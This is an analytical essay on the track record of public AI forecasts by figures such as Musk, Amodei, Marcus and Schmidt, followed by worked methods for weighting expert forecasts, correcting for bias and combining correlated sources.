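Elon Musk has more entries than anyone else in Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, a list of 44 failed forecasts. Four of his six entries are about Tesla's cars. He promised that a Tesla would drive coast to coast without human help in 2017. In April 2019 he said that Tesla would "for sure" have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. When Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it still put safety staff in the cars. He had forecast a wait of about 20 months, and 74 had passed, so the slippage factor (actual time divided by forecast time) is at least 3.7.

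His predicted date for AI smarter than people has moved less than his dates for cars. In 2020 he expected AI "vastly smarter" than humans within five years, and in 2024 he said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year". Both remarks point to 2025, so he kept roughly the same date for four years. He didn't move it until 2025, when he said that digital superintelligence might come that year and otherwise "next year for sure".

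jessicata graded the 2024 remark "mostly false", although it is too vague to count for or against him. The 2025 version is easier to grade because Musk defined superintelligence as "smarter than any human at anything". It expires on 31 December 2026 and will almost certainly fail, since AI systems still do badly at some tasks that most people find easy. Musk had also said "for sure" about the robotaxis, so a listener should not treat those words as a sign of near-certainty.

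### Altman on agents, Amodei on systems better than almost all humans

Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and materially change what companies produce. The AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss. The first half arguably came true, since software companies were using agents to write much of their code by the end of 2025. There was much less sign outside software that agents had changed what companies produce. Todd estimates that 5.7% of all work tasks were done with some kind of AI help at the end of that year. But Altman committed to very little by writing "may", as Keenable concedes, and the two halves of the forecast get different grades, so a listener who follows the rule for vague remarks would leave it out of Altman's record.

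Dario Amodei's largest forecast is still open. According to Gizmodo, he said at Davos in January 2025 that "by 2026 or 2027" there would be AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". jessicata lists a softer version, in which he called such systems "quite likely" in the next two to three years. Both versions give him until about the end of 2027. AI has since helped to prove some famous theorems, but "almost all things" covers far more than mathematics and, taken literally, includes manual work such as plumbing.

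Anthropic's written forecast will be easier to settle, because it mostly concerns intellectual work and gives a date of late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes Anthropic as apparently the only AI company with an official date, and explains why its author doubts the forecast.

Amodei also said "two or three years" in a 2023 interview, but he was describing a very different milestone, a model that would seem like a generally well-educated person over an hour's conversation. By August 2026, when the three years ran out, many users of the leading chatbots would have agreed that such a model existed. The repeated interval is therefore poor evidence for critics' suspicion that he keeps postponing the same forecast. Listeners who remember only the number of years can easily confuse the two forecasts.

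Both men have also forecast heavy job losses. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies* that they were retreating from these forecasts by May 2026. Altman said he had been wrong about white-collar work. Amodei's best-known warning, from May 2025, was that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, so it could still come true by 2030. A record of that warning should include his retreat, but the retreat doesn't settle whether the warning was wrong, particularly since both men's companies were considering stock-market listings and had reason to sound less alarming.

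### LeCun and Marcus

Many sceptical claims have no date and no test. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has often said that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. Nobody can grade that claim until somebody builds human-level AI. The AI Forecast Ledger lists as pending his view that human-level AI is about a decade away.

In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained on text, even one as powerful as a "GPT-5000", would never learn that when someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. His reason was that no text explains this. Little more than a year later, OpenAI's chatbots were answering such questions correctly. LeCun was wrong that the information was not present in any text, though he could reply that the models imitate correct answers without understanding tables.

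Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, correctly predicted in 2025 that no single AI system would solve more than four of ten difficult tasks by the end of the year. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had agreed on the tasks as the terms of a bet. jessicata judged that AI could perhaps manage the one on reading comprehension, and a reader thought Claude Opus 4.5 could probably also write the required 10,000 lines of bug-free code. That would make two tasks, still well within Marcus's limit. The forecast was fairly safe, but its number and deadline made it easy to test.

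Marcus was much less careful about mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast that AI-based "world-class mathematicians" were likely to emerge within a year. Marcus called this "pure fantasy", as Todd recounts. To judge the two men's forecasts, we need to know which of the mathematical claims of autumn 2026 are solid.

### What mathematicians have verified

Most of the evidence depends on Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Its checker rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the checker has versions in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the others. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the problem they meant to solve.

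The best-verified result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean code produced with Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a post on the Lean community blog. They had used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's statement with one that experts had already vetted. Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked the proof himself and found no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

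No person has read the whole proof. Alpöge admits that he isn't yet expert in the parts Claude worked out. In Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*, he says he chose the approach and Claude then "far outpaced me". The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was 98 or 99% sure the proof was correct.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) had announced an earlier result on 8 September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question is whether a smooth flow can break down and reach infinite speed. According to OpenAI's proof, it can if an outside force pushes the fluid. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize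 Problems, said this one had "apparently been settled".

Mathematicians told NPR that they believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). In October, a Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a real solution, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

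OpenAI has also announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describes how five outside physicists assessed the proof.

| Result | Announced in 2026 | What people outside the team have checked | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November, Alpöge with Claude | Statement and proof, with several independent checkers | Nobody understands the full argument |
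| Navier–Stokes breakdown, with an outside force | 8 September, OpenAI | Mathematicians believe it; Clay calls it apparently settled | The written and Lean proofs differ; Clay's review continues |
| Navier–Stokes breakdown, with no outside force | 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge | No full check yet | The team hasn't released a file of numerical data that the proof needs |
| Yang–Mills theory is mathematically sound | 26 October, OpenAI | The five physicists accepted the Lean version on 10 November | OpenAI hasn't released the 1,147-page written proof; the other half of the prize problem is untouched |

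On 22 November Clay's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved. Clay considers a solution only after it has been in print for two years and mathematicians have generally accepted it, so the listing is not a sign of doubt.

Schmidt's one-year forecast ran out in July 2026, about two months before the Navier–Stokes announcement. If that result counts as the first work by an AI "world-class mathematician", the forecast took 14 months instead of 12 to come true, a slippage factor of about 1.2. It could also be judged on time, since mathematicians told NPR in September that AI had begun to produce real results over the previous six months. Or it could be judged unfulfilled, because a world-class mathematician arguably also chooses good problems and explains the answers, which AI had not shown it could do.

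The two months change the scores a lot. Suppose "likely" means 70% and "pure fantasy" means 2%. With a strict July deadline, Schmidt's Brier score is 0.7², or 0.49, and Marcus's is almost zero. With a deadline at the end of September, Schmidt would have scored 0.09 and Marcus 0.96. Marcus may have been right about the date, but that autumn would have surprised someone who believed him much more than someone who believed Schmidt.

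### Are company leaders only slightly too optimistic?

In his October 2026 review of 18 months of progress, Todd writes that forecasts were generally too low, with the main exception of those from company leaders, which were a little too optimistic. He writes that a listener who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well, which amounts to multiplying their stated timelines by 1 to 3.

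The forecasts graded here are a small test of Todd's rule. Schmidt's factor of 1.2 is inside the range. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code had still not come true for merged code at Anthropic after 14 months. If we allow him the full six months, his factor is at least 2.3, which is also inside the range but could still end up outside it. Musk's robotaxi forecast is outside the range, at 3.7 or more. Todd's rule therefore seems reasonable for what AI models can do, but not for a product that also needs vehicles, regulators and a very low accident rate.

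The AI Futures Project's forecasters judged in 2026 that events had moved at about 70–90% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. Todd cites this figure when he calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. At 70% of the pace, something due in 12 months takes about 17 months. The estimate corresponds to slippage factors of roughly 1.1 to 1.4, which are also inside the range.

The forecasters' earlier figure, for 2025, was about 65%. They have since dropped some older predictions from the comparison, so the rise may not mean that progress has sped up relative to the scenario. An average pace also hides large errors in both directions. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. It also predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by the middle of 2026,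 but the forecasters saw no sign of that. A slippage factor can't describe this second error if the merger never happens.

Todd's rule is much less useful for longer forecasts. Applied to Amodei's "two to three years" at Davos, it gives a range from January 2027 to January 2034. The rule is also based on 18 months in which AI progressed unusually fast. If progress had slowed in 2025, the leaders' statements would now look far too optimistic, and the surveyed researchers' forecasts would look sound.

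### Why public scorecards mislead

Keenable's list and Boys Who Cried AI, an archive of failed predictions, contain only failures, so they can't show how often forecasters are right. Only two of Keenable's 44 statements were too pessimistic, one of them Hubert Dreyfus's about chess computers in the 1960s, but this doesn't show that forecasters are mostly optimists. The list includes only forecasts whose deadlines have passed, and pessimists tend to say "never" or "not for a long time". LeCun's claim about the table failed within about a year but would not qualify because it had no deadline.

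The AI Forecast Ledger reports that one of five settled forecasts came true. But it selects the "loudest" public predictions, and people pay more attention to "AI will replace radiologists" than to "AI will improve at about the usual rate". Several of its five grades are also doubtful, because Altman said "may", Musk's claim is vague, and the verdict on Hinton depends on a headcount he didn't predict.

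The site credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, with its one successful forecast, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In fact he and the researcher Paul Christiano had each published a probability, and neither expected the medal. Yudkowsky put it above 16% and Christiano below 8%. Yudkowsky was closer, but at 16% his Brier score is 0.84², or about 0.71, far worse than the 0.25 he would have got for saying 50%.

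jessicata graded 11 forecasts about 2025. Eight had expected too much of AI, one too little, one was partly right, and one was correct. jessicata warns that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to be those who expect AI to be impressive. A grade of "false" also conceals how large an error was. One of the eight was a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. If the Navier–Stokes proof holds, an OpenAI system of some kind did so about eight months after that deadline, whereas the typical researcher surveyed in December 2024 expected to wait until about 2054.

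Repeated forecasts distort the count further. Nine people account for 23 of the statements in Keenable's list. Musk forecast both robotaxis and hands-free driving for 2020, and both forecasts failed because they depended on the same software, which wasn't ready. Suppose someone says every January from 2017 to 2026 that driverless taxis will arrive that year, and they arrive in 2026. He gets nine misses and one success, while a sceptic who says "not this year" each time gets nine successes and one miss. The first forecaster underestimated the problem, but the sceptic may have known only that most years are uneventful. Counting each person once per milestone would remove most of this effect.

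### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Made | Last date | Result by late November 2026 | Slippage factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon: a computer is chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | Happened in 1997 | 4 |
| Minsky (disputed quotation): machine with average human intelligence | 1970 | 1978 | Missed | At least 6.5 |
| Hinton: deep learning does better than radiologists | 2016 | 2021 | Missed | No clear arrival date |
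| Musk: a million robotaxis | April 2019 | End of 2020 | Missed | At least 3.7 |
| Musk: AI smarter than any human at anything | 2025 | End of 2026 | Open, almost certain to miss | None yet |
| Altman: agents may join the workforce | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Too vague to grade | None |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Missed | At least 2.3 at Anthropic |
| Amodei: AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | January 2025 | End of 2027 | Open | None yet |
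| Schmidt: world-class AI mathematicians | July 2025 | July 2026 | Arguably two months late | About 1.2 |
| LeCun: text models never learn that the object moves with the table | January 2022 | None | Wrong in little more than a year | Too slow |
| Marcus: no system solves more than four of ten tasks | 2025 | End of 2025 | Correct | None |
| Marcus: Schmidt's forecast is fantasy | 2025 | July 2026 | Arguably right on the date, badly wrong on the prospect | Too slow |

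The 12 forecasts in the table, made by nine people, were included because they are famous, so they have the same selection problem as the public scorecards. Only two, Amodei's on code and Schmidt's on mathematics, are settled forecasts by a present or former technology chief about what AI models would do in the current boom. Both missed their dates on a strict reading. Two misses out of two would happen 25% of the time if such people met their dates half the time, and 81% of the time if they met them one time in ten. Two cases are too few to show which of those rates is closer to the truth.

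## Calculating how far to move towards the expert

The listener can use past forecasts to roughly estimate how often statements like the researcher's come true and how late the milestones tend to arrive. He must then combine these estimates with his prior to get his own probability. The method depends on whether she has said that a milestone is coming soon, named a year or given a probability. The experts, milestones and figures in the worked examples are invented unless they come with a source.

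### When the expert says "soon"

Suppose the listener gives a milestone a 30% chance of arriving within three years, and an expert then says that it will. He needs to know how often she says "soon" about milestones that do arrive in time, and how often she says it about milestones that don't. The likelihood ratio is the rate for milestones that arrive divided by the rate for those that don't, and

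new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability, so a probability of 30% gives odds of 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. The table applies the formula to two invented experts.

| Expert | Says "soon" when it is coming | Says "soon" when it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Listener's estimate if she says "soon" | Listener's estimate if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
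| Careful | 90% | 10% | 9 | 79% | 5% |
| Enthusiastic | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 39% | 10% |

For the careful expert, 0.43 × 9 gives odds of about 3.9, which is a probability of 3.9 ÷ 4.9, or 79%.

Both experts say "soon" about nine in ten of the milestones that arrive, so a list of their successes would make them look equally good. The enthusiast's "soon" is worth less because she also says it about most of the milestones that don't arrive. The listener would learn more if she didn't say "soon", since his estimate would then fall from 30% to 10%.

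The formula works only if the listener's prior doesn't already include the expert's statement, and it is easy to get this wrong with a base rate. If a third of "within three years" announcements came true, then a third is the probability for a typical milestone *after* someone has announced it. A listener who uses that third as his prior and multiplies the odds by 9 gets 82%, because he has counted the announcement twice. For a true prior, he needs either the rate at which such milestones arrive whether or not anyone announces them, or the probability he had in mind before the interview.

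He will rarely know how often the expert says "soon" about milestones that don't arrive, because few people keep lists of them. He can instead try several values for her likelihood ratio. If he thinks it is between 1.5 and 3, his estimate should be between 39% and 56%, and he can check whether his decision would change within that range.

The listener should also consider how the statement reached him. Suppose 20 laboratory heads are as careful as the expert in the first row and make their mistakes independently. Even if the milestone isn't coming, there is an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one of them will say it is. If a journalist interviews only people who say "soon", the listener was very likely to hear that forecast in either case. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, and his estimate rises from 30% to only 33%.

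### When the expert gives a date

For dates, the usual method is to weight each estimate by its precision. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) derives the rule for a judge who makes an estimate and then hears an adviser's. The judge should move halfway towards the adviser's estimate if their errors have equal variance, and 75% of the way if his errors have three times the variance of hers.

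Their rule assumes that both people are free of bias. When an expert's milestones usually arrive later than she says, the listener has to add the expected slippage to her date first. He can't be sure how large the slippage will be, so this uncertainty also goes into the weight:

w = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + expert's error variance + variance of the bias estimate)

new date = prior date + w × (expert's date + expected slippage − prior date)

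The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the middle.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Listener's prior | 2036, standard deviation 6 years |
| Expert's date | 2028 |
| Expected slippage | 2 years |
| Expert's remaining error | standard deviation 3 years |
| Uncertainty about the slippage | standard deviation 2 years |

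The expert's corrected date is 2030. The weight is 36 ÷ (36 + 9 + 4), or 0.73, so the listener moves 73% of the way from 2036 to 2030 and arrives at about 2031.6. His standard deviation falls from 6 years to about 3.1. If he had assumed she was unbiased, the weight would have been 0.8 and the result 2029.6, two years earlier.

How much a weight of 0.73 changes his forecast depends on the year. His probability that the milestone arrives by the end of 2028 rises only from 12% to 20%, while his probability that it arrives by the end of 2031 rises from 25% to 55%. If he has to decide whether to prepare for 2028, the expert has changed his mind much less than such a high weight suggests.

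The formula also assumes that his errors are unrelated to hers, although both have probably read the same public evidence. Shared evidence is a reason to give *more* weight to whichever of them is more accurate. In the example, her total error is about 3.6 years (the square root of 9 + 4) and his is 6. If the correlation between their errors is 0.6, the correct weight on her forecast is 1. Like Dawid's better-informed expert, she has then already taken into account everything he knows.

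Real distributions of dates are skewed towards late arrivals. The bell-shaped prior in the example puts about 7% of its probability before the start of 2027, even though the listener knows the milestone hadn't arrived by then. He can avoid this by working with the logarithm of the waiting time. Counting from the start of 2027, his prior is 9 years and the expert's corrected forecast is 3. If he thinks each could easily be wrong by a factor of two, he gives them equal weight, and the result is √(9 × 3), or 5.2 years, which is early 2032. The 80% range runs from late 2029 to late 2036, extending much further after the central date than before it. Slippage factors also fit this method well, because they multiply a waiting time.

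Neither version allows for the possibility that the milestone never arrives. If the listener thinks there is a 15% chance of that, he should spread only the other 85% over the dates.

### When the expert states a probability

For a stated probability, the listener can correct the expert's figure and then move part of the way towards it. It is best to do this in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

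new log-odds = prior log-odds + w × (corrected expert's log-odds − prior log-odds)

The optimistic researcher from the first section gives her milestone an 80% chance, but only five of her ten earlier forecasts at 80% came true. Before hearing her forecast, the listener gave the milestone a 20% chance.

1. He corrects her 80% to 50%, because that is how often her 80% forecasts have come true.
2. He converts both figures to log-odds. His 20% becomes −1.39, and the corrected 50% becomes 0.
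3. He decides on a weight of 0.5, so his new log-odds are −0.69.
4. He converts this back to a probability, which is 33%.

He can choose a rough weight by comparing amounts of evidence. If he has n graded forecasts from the expert and thinks his own prior is worth k past cases, he can use w = n ÷ (n + k). The weight of 0.5 comes from her ten forecasts and a prior he thinks is worth ten cases. If only two of her forecasts had come due, and one was correct, the weight would be 2 ÷ 12 and his estimate would rise only to 24%. Even ten forecasts are thin evidence. If five of her ten 80% forecasts came true, her long-run success rate on such forecasts could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

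Averaging in log-odds matters most when a probability is near 0 or 1. The ordinary average of 1% and 50% is 25.5%, which discards most of the reason for saying 1%. The average in log-odds is about 9%. However, this also gives experts who make extreme claims a lot of influence. With a weight of 0.5 and no correction to the researcher's figure, the listener would end at 60% if she said 90%, and at 94% if she said 99.9%. Hardly any experts have made enough graded forecasts to show that events they call 99.9% likely happen more often than those they call 90% likely. Before using a figure that extreme, the listener should lower it to the highest success rate that her record can support.

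### When the listener misjudges who knows more

The weight a listener gives the expert depends on how accurate he thinks each of them is, and he may be badly wrong about this. Bednarik and Schultze compare three strategies: weighting the two estimates by precision, averaging them equally, and choosing whichever one looks better. The table applies their formulas to the 2036 example, after the correction for slippage. "Overrates himself" means that the listener thinks the ratio of the two variances is three times as favourable to him as it is.

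| Strategy | Typical error if he judges accuracy correctly | If he overrates himself threefold | If he overrates the expert threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better-looking estimate | 3.6 years | 6.0 years | 3.6 years |
| Average the two | 3.5 years | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |
| Weight by precision | 3.1 years | 3.6 years | 3.3 years |

Weighting the two estimates works best if he judges their accuracy correctly. If he overrates himself, weighting does slightly worse than a plain average, but choosing one estimate does far worse, because he keeps his own and ignores hers. Even when he correctly identifies her as the better forecaster, adopting her corrected date does slightly worse than averaging it with his own. According to Bednarik and Schultze, choosing the better estimate beats averaging only if the other estimate's error variance is more than three times as large.

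Averaging does well because two people often err in opposite directions. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) includes a sample question about when the Suez Canal opened. The respondent's first answer is 1905 and the adviser's is 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so they are wrong by 36 and 39 years, but the midpoint is wrong by less than two. When both estimates err in the same direction, the error of the average lies between the two individual errors. Averaging can't remove a bias that both people share, so the correction for slippage has to come first.

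In 2009, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick built a model to compare averaging two people's estimates with choosing one of them. According to Bednarik and Schultze's summary, averaging is better in most situations, but choosing is better when one person is much more accurate and it's easy to tell which, especially if the two share a bias. People choose far more often than this would justify. In Soll and Larrick's four experiments, participants chose one estimate in close to half of cases and averaged in only about a fifth.

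A listener who has corrected for bias and can't tell whether he or the expert is more accurate should move his forecast halfway to the expert's. He needs some evidence about their accuracy, such as several graded forecasts, before he moves much more or less than that.

### How much people move in experiments

People usually move less than halfway. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion. In Yaniv's later study, 30 students with a financial reason to be accurate estimated the dates of 15 historical events, saw another student's estimates and could then revise their own. The advisers were strangers from much the same group, so equal weights would have been sensible, but the students gave the advice an average weight of 0.27. If the respondent in the Suez example had given it that weight, he would have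 said 1885 and been wrong by about 16 years.

On average, people give an adviser's estimate less weight than their own, even when the adviser sounds good. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people. Equal weight would mean moving 50% of the way towards the adviser. People moved an average of 32% towards an adviser whose description suggested poor advice, 37% towards one with a neutral description and 48% towards one who sounded good. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter, notes that even equal weight is too little for an expert who is more accurate on average.

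People may move too little towards an adviser even when they know how good the adviser is. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, with advice from seven artificial advisers that differed in accuracy and confidence. In one experiment, participants were told how accurate and confident each adviser was, and how accurate and confident they were themselves. They still moved only 35% of the way towards the advice on average, although the advisers were as accurate as they were overall. They lost the most from this with the best advisers. Participants also relied too much on advisers that were generally overconfident, and paid too little attention to how an adviser's confidence varied from one answer to the next.

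These results don't show that the public gives too little weight to heads of AI laboratories. The experimental advisers had nothing to gain from their answers, and most of the questions were about existing facts. A listener who discounts a stranger's guess about the Suez Canal might still give too much weight to a famous executive who sounds certain, as the participants did with overconfident advisers. People could also give an expert too little weight after one well-known wrong forecast, such as Hinton's about radiologists. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people revise an adviser's reputation asymmetrically, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

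A listener can use two simple methods to reduce his habit of favouring his own opinion. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* reports that people often ignored advice when revising their own estimate, but averaged when combining estimates from two other people. A listener can therefore write down his prior and treat it as a stranger's. In *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel prevented some participants from forming an opinion before they saw other people's estimates of the calories in various foods, and those participants used the estimates better. The listener still needs a prior, but he can take it from a base rate instead of his own feeling about the milestone.

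### Several experts who agree

Five experts who agree should move the listener further than one, but usually not much further. Suppose each expert's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r. The variance of the experts' average is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

If the errors were independent, r would be 0 and the variance would be σ² ÷ n. Comparing the two shows that n correlated experts are worth only this many independent ones:

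n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation between errors | Two experts | Five experts | Twenty experts | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, call the upper bounds on the information from groups of dependent experts "remarkably low". At a correlation of 0.6, even a thousand experts provide less information than two independent ones.

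In the 2036 example, suppose five experts all say 2028 and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. Averaging their forecasts reduces the error variance from 9 to about 6.1. The variance of the bias estimate stays at 4, because the listener is unsure about a slippage that all five share. The weight on the experts rises from 0.73 to 0.78, so the other four move his date by about three months, from 2031.6 to 2031.3. If he had treated all five forecasts, including their biases, as independent, he would have reached 2030.4.

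Nobody publishes a correlation for the heads of AI laboratories, so the listener must estimate one. If the experts' past forecasts are available, he can check whether they missed the same events in the same direction. Otherwise he can consider how much evidence they share. Researchers in one laboratory see the same unpublished results, and most people in the field use the same published benchmarks and believe that more computing power will help. A correlation of 0.6 or more seems reasonable within a laboratory, and perhaps 0.4 between laboratories. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* found that the combined forecast is quite sensitive to dependence between the sources, so the choice of correlation matters.

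Multiplying likelihood ratios makes the mistake worse, as with the four tournament results. If five colleagues say "soon" because of the same test result, and each statement alone has a ratio of 3, multiplying them moves the listener from 30% to 99% when he should be at 56%. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky argue in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (2009) that people make this mistake in both directions, underestimating independent opinions that seem to conflict and taking some confidence from agreement among opinions that aren't independent.

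Participants in experiments have also tended to give a group too little weight. Yaniv (2012) reports that people give others' opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. This wastes most of the extra information when the opinions come from independent strangers, but it would be close to correct for five experts from the same laboratory.

Agreement between experts is stronger evidence when they reached it in different ways, as when a chip designer and an economist who distrust each other's methods both forecast 2030.

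### Giving better forecasters more weight

Some experts on a panel will be more accurate than others. Roger Cooke's Classical Model, a method that risk analysts use in many fields, tests the experts and weights them by the results. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the procedure:

1. The analyst chooses "seed" questions from the experts' field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst knows them or will soon find out.
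2. For each question, every expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. She should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the high one.
3. The analyst calculates a calibration score, based on how often the true answers fell into each part of the expert's ranges.
4. The analyst also calculates an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
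5. The two scores multiplied together give the expert's weight. Experts with very poor calibration can get no weight at all.

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. On 20 seed questions, a calibrated expert should have about one true answer below her low value, nine in each of the two middle parts and one above her high value. An expert whose counts are 1, 8, 10 and 1 scores about 0.97. An expert whose counts are 5, 5, 5 and 5 scores about 0.0001, because half of the answers fell outside her 90% ranges. Even if the second expert's information score is twice as high, the first gets almost all the weight. The method therefore gives very little weight to experts whose ranges are narrow and often miss the true answer.

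According to Hanea and Nane, weights based on performance do better when the aim is to describe uncertainty, but equal weights often do just as well for a single best estimate. They acknowledge that some researchers on expert judgement don't consider the method appropriate.

The seed questions have to resemble the real question. Hanea and Nane give the example of asking experts in November about European vaccination rates that an official report will publish in December. The AI equivalent would be asking about benchmark scores due next month. But Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that skill at one type of task carries over to another, and a couple of studies they cite found a negative relationship between performance on two types of estimate. In AI, accuracy on near-term benchmarks has so far not helped to identify the better long-range forecasters. Weights based on next month's scores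 would therefore be useful for forecasts about next year, but much less useful for a milestone five years away.

Another advantage of equal weights is that nobody has to estimate them. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) describes a finance chief who must choose between a panel's average forecast and that of the economist who had been its most accurate member over the previous six months. She may be the best forecaster, or her lead may not last, like that of the early winners in the newsletter that Laster and colleagues studied. Estimating weights gets harder as the panel grows, because each new member adds a weight that the analyst may get wrong.

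Bednarik and Schultze accept that choosing the best expert, or a small group of the best, can usually beat the average if there is enough data to identify them reliably. There is usually too little data to do this for public forecasts about AI. A listener can reasonably leave out people with plainly bad records on similar questions and weight the rest equally.

### Adding a trend

A measured trend can count as another forecaster, with its own date and its own error. To combine several independent sources, the listener divides each date by its variance, adds the results and divides by the sum of the precisions:

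new date = Σ(date ÷ variance) ÷ Σ(1 ÷ variance)

Suppose a trend in test scores suggests that the milestone in the example will arrive in 2033, with a standard deviation of 4 years. Most of this uncertainty comes from not knowing which score corresponds to the milestone. Combining the trend with the listener's prior and the expert's corrected date gives 2032.1, with a standard deviation of 2.4 years.

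However, the expert has almost certainly seen the trend and probably used it. *Combining Overlapping Information* studies experts whose opinions are dependent because they share information, and the same kind of dependence applies to the expert and the trend. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best estimate becomes 2032.3, with a standard deviation of 2.9 years. Ignoring this correlation would count the trend twice, which in this case hardly changes the date but makes the listener too confident in it.

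If the expert can explain why her forecast differs from the trend, someone weighing the two can reduce their overlap by judging her reason, such as a new training method, as a separate piece of evidence.

### AI forecasting systems in late 2026

In 2026 a listener can also get a forecast from an AI system within minutes, and these systems are now very good at ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with superforecasters in a test called ForecastBench, and it reported in July 2026 that several systems had probably reached the superforecasters' level. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which often concern one-off events. Many systems probably do better than superforecasters on questions about the next value in a data series.

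The comparison relies partly on estimates, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The margins of error also overlap, so the results are better evidence that AI and superforecasters are equal than that AI is ahead. In May, the best human forecasters were still ahead of individual AI systems in some live contests.

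AI systems are least proven on the questions that interest our listener. Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely one event is if another happens first. Nobody has yet shown that they forecast well over many years. They have also underestimated AI progress, as human superforecasters have. In summer 2026 both gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September. Researchers at the institute say that asking a system to assume fast progress doesn't solve the problem, because the system just raises all its estimates about AI without working out what the assumption implies.

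The listener can still use such a system for parts of the problem. It could estimate whether a company will finish a data centre by June, or find twenty earlier announcements like the expert's and check how they turned out. He should give its estimate of the AI milestone's date a large variance and allow for the possibility that the estimated date is too late.

He should ask the AI system for its own forecast before mentioning the expert's. Even then, the system may have seen her forecast in its training data or in a web search, so its agreement with her is not fully independent. Asking five systems helps less than it seems to, because they have learnt from much of the same text. The table for correlated experts applies to them too.

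### Discounting a bias twice

Listeners who know that an expert is optimistic often correct for it more than once. In the 2036 example, adding two years to the expert's date already corrects for her expected optimism, and the variance of the bias estimate accounts for the chance that two years is the wrong correction. If the listener then halves the weight because she is an optimist, he corrects for the same bias again, and his estimate moves from 2031.6 to 2033.8.

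A bias should lower the weight given to an expert's forecasts only if it makes them less informative. If her dates were always exactly two years too early, they would be perfectly informative, because adding two years to each would give the right answer. The clinical-trial investigators' forecasts of completion dates needed both a correction and a low weight.

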